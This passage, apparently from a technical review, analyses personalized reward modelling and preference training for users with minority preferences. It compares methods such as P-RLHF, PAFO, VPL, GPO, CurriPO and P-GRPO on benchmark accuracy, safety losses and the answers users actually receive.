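P-RLHF raised minority accuracy by 14 points on Personal-LLM and 38 on DSP, but its learned offsets may not account for the whole gain. Its scores are identical to those of the base model that PAFO builds on, and that model's prompt also includes some of the user's earlier favourite answers. On DSP, one such answer is enough to show the user's preferred style. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of earlier answers in PAFO's prompt, adding the first improved accuracy much more than adding a second.

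### Why common preferences dominate training

A personalized model can fail to learn a rare preference that it is able to represent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which adds up errors over all comparisons, so common preferences produce more frequent and more consistent corrections to the model.

Suppose each user in the population of 1,000 makes 20 comparisons and a developer trains P-RLHF on them. All 20,000 comparisons adjust the language model and the common embedding e_0. Majority users make about 3,300 of the comparisons on disputed pairs, and rare-type users make only about 33. The personal offsets have to separate the ten rare-type users from everybody else, but each offset depends on about three disputed comparisons, and people pick the answer they don't favour one time in five.

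The language model also has to learn how an offset should change its scores. It can learn this from thousands of comparisons when the offset represents a common taste, but for the rare type's taste, the same 33 comparisons have to determine both each user's offset and its effect on the scores.

GPO has a similar problem. Its network can reduce the loss on most training users by predicting the majority's choice, whatever comparisons it receives. Learning to respond to unusual comparisons helps only with the few users who make them. In Dong and colleagues' test, one in eight training users was user 8, which may be why GPO did so much better there, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

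### Training a specialist and combining it with the general model

PAFO tries to give the minority more influence without sacrificing the majority. It has three steps:

1. Train a personalized model on everyone's comparisons. This serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Copy that model and continue training the copy on a minority group's comparisons alone. This produces the minority's specialist.
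3. Start a final model from a minority specialist and train it on everybody's comparisons, using the relevant specialist's predictions as an additional target.

This last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. If m_T is the specialist's reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and m_S is the final model's, then

loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × CE(σ(m_T), σ(m_S)).

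CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose that on a disputed pair, a rare-type specialist gives its type's answer an 80% chance and the final model gives it 25%. The cross-entropy is then 1.17, and it would fall to 0.50 if the final model also predicted 80%. This term might help real users more than simulated ones, because people sometimes accidentally pick the answer they don't favour. The ordinary loss then pushes the model toward that answer, but a good specialist's prediction still pushes it toward the one they prefer.

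In one DSP test, a user who likes a literary style compared two answers about job hunting, one in verse and one plainer. P-RLHF's reward gap corresponds to a 2% chance that the user would choose the verse, compared with 66% for PAFO's.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the steps separately.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
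| Trained on everyone (P-RLHF) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Distillation from the general model only | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary training in place of distillation | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The specialist's results are the most informative about how much feedback a minority user needs. On Personal-LLM, it trained on 300 minority comparisons that the general model had already used, yet its minority accuracy was 16 points higher than the general model's. Joint training had therefore left much of the information in those comparisons unused. Some of the gain may come from additional passes over the data, since the general model saw each comparison only twice on Personal-LLM and once on DSP. But 20 comparisons per user were enough to do much better than joint training,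 at least for consistent users when the model could also learn from others in the minority.

The specialist lowered the majority's accuracy by 15 points on Personal-LLM and 29 on DSP. PAFO avoided that loss but kept only about 30% of the specialist's gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

A developer who knows each user's group could send minority users to the specialist model and everyone else to the general one. Overall accuracy would then be 88.9% on Personal-LLM and 79.0% on DSP, slightly above PAFO's 88.7% and 78.1%. Minority accuracy would be 12 and 8 points higher than PAFO's. Zhao and colleagues designed PAFO for use when users' groups are unknown after deployment. But their test users are the same people as their training users, and the model receives their identifiers, so the developer could look up each user's group. PAFO's advantage would be in serving new users, whom these experiments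 don't include.

Zhao and colleagues also argue theoretically that distillation moves the model in a direction that helps every group. The proof assumes that, on every comparison, the specialist is at least as confident in the chosen answer as the final model is. A specialist with little training data will sometimes be wrong where the final model is right, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest groups.

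### Reweighting and regularization

Reweighting, a simpler method, puts extra weight on minority users' comparisons. On Personal-LLM, PAFO scores 75.0% and reweighting scores 73.3%, a difference of five comparisons out of 300. Even if PAFO got every comparison right that reweighting did, plus those five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. If reweighting also got some right that PAFO missed, the p-value would be higher. The table gives one result per method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

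On DSP, PAFO was right on 26 more of the 1,500 minority comparisons and about 200 more of the 8,500 majority comparisons. Its advantage is more convincing for the majority.

The reweighting in this test was also mild. Zhao and colleagues added at most 30% to the minority's weight, and among the settings that improved fairness, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy. Adding 30% raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight to only 18.7%. In the running example, it would raise the rare type's share from 1% to 1.3%. The results therefore don't show what stronger reweighting could do. On Personal-LLM, both groups did better with reweighting than under plain P-RLHF, so the results also don't support a general rule that reweighting helps one group at the other's expense.

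Regularization penalizes differences between users' reward distributions. Compared with P-RLHF, it changed minority accuracy by one point or less on both datasets. That is unsurprising, because two users can have the same reward distribution and still prefer opposite answers.

Reweighting and PAFO both require knowing which training users belong to the minority, which is easy only with simulated users. If a developer in the running example instead trained the specialist on the 15% of users who agreed least with the majority vote after 20 comparisons each, only about 3% of the training data would come from rare-type users. The specialist would mostly learn a noisier version of the majority's preferences.

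### Gains over a shared model and gaps between users

Dong and colleagues write that personalization protects minority viewpoints, while Zhao and colleagues find that it can inherit the imbalance in its training data. These findings are compatible, partly because the studies address different questions. A personalized model can be much more accurate for minority users than a shared model and still be less accurate for them than for everyone else. P-RLHF, which both studies tested, showed this pattern in all three sets of results.

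| Test | Minority gain over shared model | Majority gain over shared model | Remaining gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Personal-LLM | 22 points | 11 points | 31 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, Personal-LLM | 14 points | 1 point | 19 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, DSP | 38 points | 0 points | 9 points |

The strongest evidence that personalization protects minority users also comes from separate models, which the majority can't influence. Zhao and colleagues criticize models trained on everyone together. Their own minority specialist did much better for the minority than joint training did, which matches Dong and colleagues' result.

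Separate models are practical only when each user or group supplies many comparisons. User 8 probably supplied more than 1,000. Zhao and colleagues had 20 from each minority user, so they had to pool comparisons from several users and start their specialist model from one that already predicted the common preferences.

Results for VPL and GPO show that personalization doesn't guarantee higher accuracy for minority users. In Dong and colleagues' test, VPL gave no user more than a negligible improvement over the shared model, and in Zhao and colleagues' test it did worse than the shared model for minority users. GPO's accuracy for minority users was 81% in one study and 34% in the other, on different populations built from the same dataset. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked for one unusual user will work for another.

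### Losses on safety and reasoning

Fitting a reward model to people's preferences can also make it worse at judging things that shouldn't depend on taste. Dong and colleagues started with the general-purpose reward model, which already did well on safety and reasoning, and trained it further on each dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. They report declines of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

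| Model | Personal-LLM, safety | Personal-LLM, reasoning | P-SOUPS, safety | P-SOUPS, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Shared | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
| Conditional | 83% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Separate | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

The name is misleading, because the shared model, which ignores who the user is, lost more than the separate models did. On P-SOUPS, its safety score fell by 22 points and its reasoning score by 26, compared with 10 and seven for separate models. The separate models' largest loss was 20 points, on ordinary chat. Further training on these datasets therefore seems to have caused the damage, whether or not the model took the user into account. Users in P-SOUPS make opposing choices, so a shared model trains on contradictory examples, which may have made its losses worse. On TL;DR, separate models lost nothing on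 safety or reasoning.

The published scores are averages over users. A model fitted to someone like user 8 could lose more accuracy than average, since that user often prefers answers that most others reject, but these experiments don't test that. A developer who personalizes for minority users would have to check the safety and reasoning of each such user's model, because an average could hide one model's failure.

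### Evidence from real people

Simulated users can match a population's average preferences while often getting individuals' preferences wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to try four language models, and had GPT-4o play each participant from a profile of their background, values and stated preferences. GPT-4o's overall ratings of the four models closely matched the participants' own. But when it read a participant's conversations and guessed which model that person liked best, it was right only 40.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The users in Personal-LLM are scoring formulas rather than role-played people, so *PRISM-X* doesn't test them directly, but its results are a reason to trust simulations less on individual users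 than on averages.

On real annotators, P-RLHF's benefits are harder to attribute to personalization. Li and colleagues trained it on 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active TL;DR annotators. It predicted those annotators' other choices with 61.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a shared model. For new annotators, it used only the common embedding e_0 and scored 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the shared model. Both groups gained 1.45 points. Since P-RLHF had no personal information about the new annotators, its advantage for the known ones may also have come from something other than their offsets. With α set to 1, which removes the e_0 part of the loss, P-RLHF did worse than the shared model for both groups.

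Separate models do poorly when real people supply little feedback. *EXACT* (2026) tested reward models fitted separately to ten randomly chosen PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each. These models averaged 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% accuracy with three different base models. With at most 200 comparisons in total, each average has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. The results are compatible with a small benefit or none, and are far below the 71% that Dong and colleagues' separate model achieved for user 8 with much more feedback and perfectly consistent answers.

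Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing small groups of real people, by measuring accuracy on clusters of PRISM samples. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A cluster of the median size, 105 samples, would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance could explain the whole spread. These results don't show that P-GenRM is less accurate for any particular cluster, but the test could easily miss a ten-point disadvantage in a small one. Other personalized methods did worse on the same data. VPL averaged five points below a shared model, and GPO averaged six points below it.

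PRISM may also contain few people as contrary as user 8. Participants gave each answer a rating from 0 to 100, and Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants:

rating = slope × shared reward + offset.

Raj then moved each participant's slope towards the population average, keeping a fraction

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

of the difference, where τ² is the variance of true slopes between people and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. The offsets received the same treatment. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3. Individual lines without the adjustment had an error of 23.7.

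The correction left accuracy on comparisons at 68.3%, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number (the slope) and adding a constant (the offset) does not change their order. It did improve the predicted probabilities, lowering the average loss on comparisons by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of participants with unusual offsets. However, an offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers, so the gain must come from those participants' slopes.

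Sorting participants by demographic group would not have identified these people. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted participants' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically reliable, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation.

After the adjustment, only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope, meaning their ratings tended to fall as the shared reward rose. Someone like user 8, who usually prefers the answer the shared model ranks lower, should have a negative slope. Moving slopes towards the average could hide a few such people, but probably not many.

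Milder disagreement would be much harder to detect. In the running example, a rare-type user agrees with the majority on five pairs in six and disagrees on one, so their slope would be 5/6 − 1/6, or two-thirds of a majority user's. A majority user with weaker preferences could have the same slope. Raj's correction would make the model less confident about the rare-type user's choices, but the model would still rank every disputed pair as the majority does.

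## Whether a more accurate reward changes the answers users receive

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them. A system can use the scores for best-of-N sampling, for training the language model (the policy), or for reward-guided decoding. Guided decoding leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward to influence each word as the model writes. With policy training or guided decoding, a minority user can keep getting the majority's answers even when the reward model correctly ranks the answers that user compared.

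### Why the size of the reward gap matters

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it. In policy training with a drift penalty β, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π is the starting language model. In guided decoding, the language model proposes its likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words), and the system picks the token v with the highest

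log π(v | text so far) + λ × r(text so far, v).

The guidance weight λ sets how much the reward influences the answer. Both formulas balance the reward against what the language model would have written without it, so a small difference in reward between two answers may change little about what the user receives, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

Suppose a rare-type user in the population of 1,000 asks a question on which the two types prefer different answers. The language model learned mostly from the majority, so it writes the majority's answer 80% of the time and the rare type's answer 20% of the time. The reward comes from an ideal mixture model that has both types' preferences built in. After about 40 comparisons, a typical rare-type user has picked their own type's answer four more times than the majority's on disputed pairs, and the mixture model gives them a 72% probability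 of being the rare type. After about 60 comparisons, the lead is six and the probability is 98%.

| Reward | Gap in favour of the rare type's answer | Best of eight | Trained policy, β = 0.5 | Guided decoding, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −1.35 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixture, 40 comparisons | 0.54 | 83% | 43% | 0% |
| Mixture, 60 comparisons | 1.30 | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| True reward | 1.39 | 83% | 80% | 100% |

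The last three columns give the chance that the user receives their own type's answer. The guided-decoding column is simplified to a choice between two whole answers. After 40 comparisons the reward ranks disputed pairs correctly, but only best-of-eight usually delivers the right answer. It fails 17% of the time, when none of the eight answers is the kind the user wants. With a guidance weight below 1, even the true reward couldn't overcome the language model's initial leaning, however many comparisons the user made.

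Ranking accuracy also counts many pairs that don't affect which answer the user sees. With sixteen answers, the user gets the best one whenever the reward model ranks it first, even if the model orders the rest at random and so ranks only about 56% of the 120 pairs correctly. A model that swaps only the best two answers ranks 99% of the pairs correctly, but the user gets the second-best answer.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of general reward models and the quality of the resulting policy. *Personalized RewardBench* used six reward models, none of which received information about the user, to choose among 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model. Another language model then judged the answers against each user's stated needs. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality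 was 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results can't establish whether the benchmark predicts answer quality.

### Steering the language model word by word

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a more accurate personalized reward changes the answers users receive. They used guided decoding because training a separate policy for every user would take too much compute and best-of-N is slow. They trained each reward model on one set of users and adapted it to new ones.

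| Dataset | Training users (comparisons each) | New users (comparisons each) | Size of guided language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22) | 139 (14.5) | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | 0.5 to 7 billion |

The new users' comparisons include those for adaptation and those for testing. The reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for TL;DR and 0.5 billion for the others.

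Their main measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs on which the guided system scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. An answer's score is

s(y) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | earlier text) + λ × r(y_t | earlier text)],

summed over its tokens. Reward accuracy uses the reward alone. Neither measure requires the system to write anything.

| Method | TL;DR, reward | TL;DR, policy (1.7B) | PRISM, reward, one pair per user | PRISM, reward, all pairs | PRISM, policy (7B) |
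|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 73.7% | 60.3% | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% | – | 70.7% | 62.5% | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 74.3% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| Small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% | 58.0% |
| Language model with no reward | – | 64.6% | – | – | – |

On TL;DR, reward accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly correlated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures order everything the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. LoRe did well on both measures. At the largest size, the seven other methods with both scores form 21 pairs, and in 16 of them the method with the more accurate reward had the lower policy accuracy. PAL has no policy accuracy score because it doesn't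 support guided decoding.

Answer length may explain part of this. The paper's guided scores add up log-probabilities over all tokens, which favours short answers, while its unguided score averages them per token. A guided system can therefore fall below the unguided one even if its reward does no harm.

On PRISM, the shared model's reward was more accurate than any personalized one, at 77.9% against at most 74.3%. These figures use one comparison from each of 139 people, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On all the new users' test comparisons, the lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8. Rezk and colleagues also report that VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite its less accurate reward. VPL did lead with the two smaller language models, but the shared model was slightly ahead with the two larger ones. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

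The test conditions may explain some of the personalized methods' poor results. PReF's original version of PRISM had simulated choices from 50 users for every prompt, while this test used the real participants' sparse choices. LoRe's published code also doesn't reproduce the method's original PRISM results.

### Comparing answers with what users wrote

Pref-LaMP, built by Rezk and colleagues, tests the generated text directly. Each user is a researcher, each prompt is the abstract of one of their papers, and the preferred answer is the title they gave it. The rejected answer is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. The language model writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the researcher's.

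| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or examples | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Eight random past examples | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight similar past examples | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

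LoRe's reward was 19 points less accurate than the shared one, yet the titles generated with the two rewards scored the same at every size. The rewards may have barely affected the wording, in which case the small gain over the unguided model came from something else in the decoding procedure. Across all methods, reward accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 (τ between −0.11 and −0.15).

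A reward model's scores for the output it guided were also a poor guide to how much that output had improved. The shared reward scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.3 to 1.6 points.

The methods in the last two rows use no reward model. Instead, they put some of the user's past examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract. For language models with 3 billion parameters or more, both methods beat every reward-guided method. At 7 billion, using similar examples scored 2.9 points higher than the best personalized reward, and using more than eight examples raised the score further. Smaller models did better with reward guidance. Part of the gain from using past examples may come from vocabulary, since a researcher's papers on related topics tend to share technical terms.

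Past examples have an advantage for a minority user because they don't require similar people in the reward model's training data. But in the running example, eight random comparisons from a rare-type user would include only 1.3 disputed ones on average, and none 23% of the time. Choosing examples by similarity might help if questions on the same topic tend to raise the same disagreement.

Pref-LaMP can't show whether a more accurate reward changes the answers users receive, because it has no comparisons on which users disagree. The title that fits the abstract is the right answer for every user, which is why a shared reward reaches 85% accuracy. Rezk and colleagues also don't break down their results by how rare a user's preferences are.

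Most of the study's conclusions also apply only to guided decoding, which uses the reward model to score unfinished answers, although most reward models are trained on finished ones. The weak relationship between reward accuracy and policy accuracy therefore doesn't extend to best-of-N or policy training. The advantage of past examples doesn't either, because the study compared them only with guided systems and a personalized form of direct preference optimization. The comparison of reward accuracy on PRISM doesn't depend on how the system generates text.

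### Users whose rewards are hard to train on

In policy training, an accurate reward can fail because it barely separates the answers the language model currently writes. Training then has little to reinforce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(variance of the reward over the starting model's answers)^(−1/3).

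In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on six different rewards. Five were 59–66% accurate on the model's own answers. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but the differences between its scores had been shrunk. Training on the sixth raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the training reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the model eventually exploits an inaccurate reward's mistakes.

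Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that this creates a new group of underserved users, whose rewards are accurate but hard to optimize. They tested the idea on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with scripted users who each wanted a particular speed, or a combination of speed with energy use or height. Each user had a separate reward model that was at least 90% accurate on held-out comparisons. The usual approach, which trains one policy per user from the same starting policy, mostly served users who wanted slow movement.

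Their method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others. It keeps every policy it has trained and repeats four steps:

1. Score each stored policy under every user's reward, as a percentile of a fixed pool of behaviours.
2. Set aside users for whom no stored policy reaches the 60th percentile. Among the rest, pick the one whose best policy scores lowest.
3. Train on that user's reward, starting from that best policy and penalizing drift from it.
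4. Store the result.

At the end, each user gets the stored policy that scores highest under their own reward. The next table shows satisfaction for 100 users with error-free feedback, on a scale where 1 means the robot always moves exactly as the user wants.

| Task | Average, separate training | Average, CurriPO | Worst-served user, separate training | Worst-served user, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
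| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.280 | 0.011 | 0.077 |

Training took 1.6 hours instead of 22. Longer separate training didn't help the hardest users. For a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 when Kim and Choi increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. CurriPO reached 0.445, but only 0.128 when it went through the intermediate users in random order.

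These users were hard to serve because of what they wanted, which wasn't necessarily rare. The study drew target speeds evenly from a range, so a fast target was as common as a slow one. A rare type of user could have the same problem if the language model almost never writes the answers they prefer. CurriPO would help only if other users wanted something in between. In the population of 1,000, the 990 majority users all want the same thing, so they provide no intermediate steps. Kim and Choi leave language models and real users to future work.

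### Adjusting the training signal for each group

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) warns that AI agents can repeat a shared reward's bias at every step of a long task, and proposes optimizing the reward separately for each kind of preference. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change a smaller part of training. They start from GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one in proportion to its advantage,

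(reward − mean of this batch of answers) / standard deviation of this batch.

P-GRPO instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for the user's preference group, so it requires knowing each training user's group.

The motivating example for P-GRPO has three groups whose answers pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the pass rate, or 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the first two groups influence training less. However, P-GRPO gives the same three numbers, because a group's long-run mean and standard deviation are also ρ and √(ρ(1 − ρ)). The methods differ only when prompts within a group vary in difficulty or when a batch is unrepresentative. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from them, while P-GRPO reinforces them if that reward is above the group's long-run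 mean. Neither method changes how often a group appears, so a group that makes up 1% of users still supplies 1% of the prompts.

The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. An 8-billion-parameter language model had four options from which to pick the film a user watched next. Wang and colleagues divided users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
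|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Keeping one running average for everyone gave 73.0% accuracy, so roughly a third of the gain didn't depend on the clusters. With random cluster labels, accuracy fell to 72.0%.

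The evidence that P-GRPO treats groups more equally is much weaker. A gain of 3.8 points with that p-value implies at most about 2,500 test questions, or 250 per cluster. With that few questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about eight points between the best and worst of ten equally well-served clusters. The one-average version's gap was 10.1 points, smaller than P-GRPO's, and P-GRPO's gap grew to 26.9 points with 50 clusters.

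Wang and colleagues also used two language models to compare generated text. The models picked P-GRPO's text over GRPO's for 50–56% of music descriptions and 67–75% of book reviews. The book reviews were clustered by star rating, so that result measures how well the text matches a requested rating more than how well the method serves different people. The rewards in all these experiments came from correct answers or similarity to reference texts rather than a learned reward model, so the results don't show how well P-GRPO works when the reward is unreliable for a rare group.

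### Enough feedback, judged by the answers

The number of comparisons a minority user needs depends on how the system uses the reward. In the example at the start of this section, best-of-eight favours the rare type's answer once the user has a lead of four disputed picks, after about 40 comparisons. Guided decoding and the trained policy need a lead of five, or about 50 comparisons. A stronger drift penalty or a lower guidance weight raises the number of comparisons they need, possibly without limit. If the language model never writes the kind of answer the user wants, more feedback won't help with any of the three methods until someone changes the model.

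Developers can check whether feedback was enough by showing minority users answers from the personalized and shared systems without saying which is which. The PReF trial with 28 volunteers made a similar comparison but didn't select people with rare preferences.

Such a test works best on prompts where the two systems answer differently. Suppose personalization works perfectly for the ten rare-type users and changes the answer on one prompt in six. Those users would prefer the personalized answer 80% of the time on the changed prompts and choose at random on the rest, for an overall win rate of 55%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 780 judgments across all prompts, but only about 20 if the test used just the changed ones.
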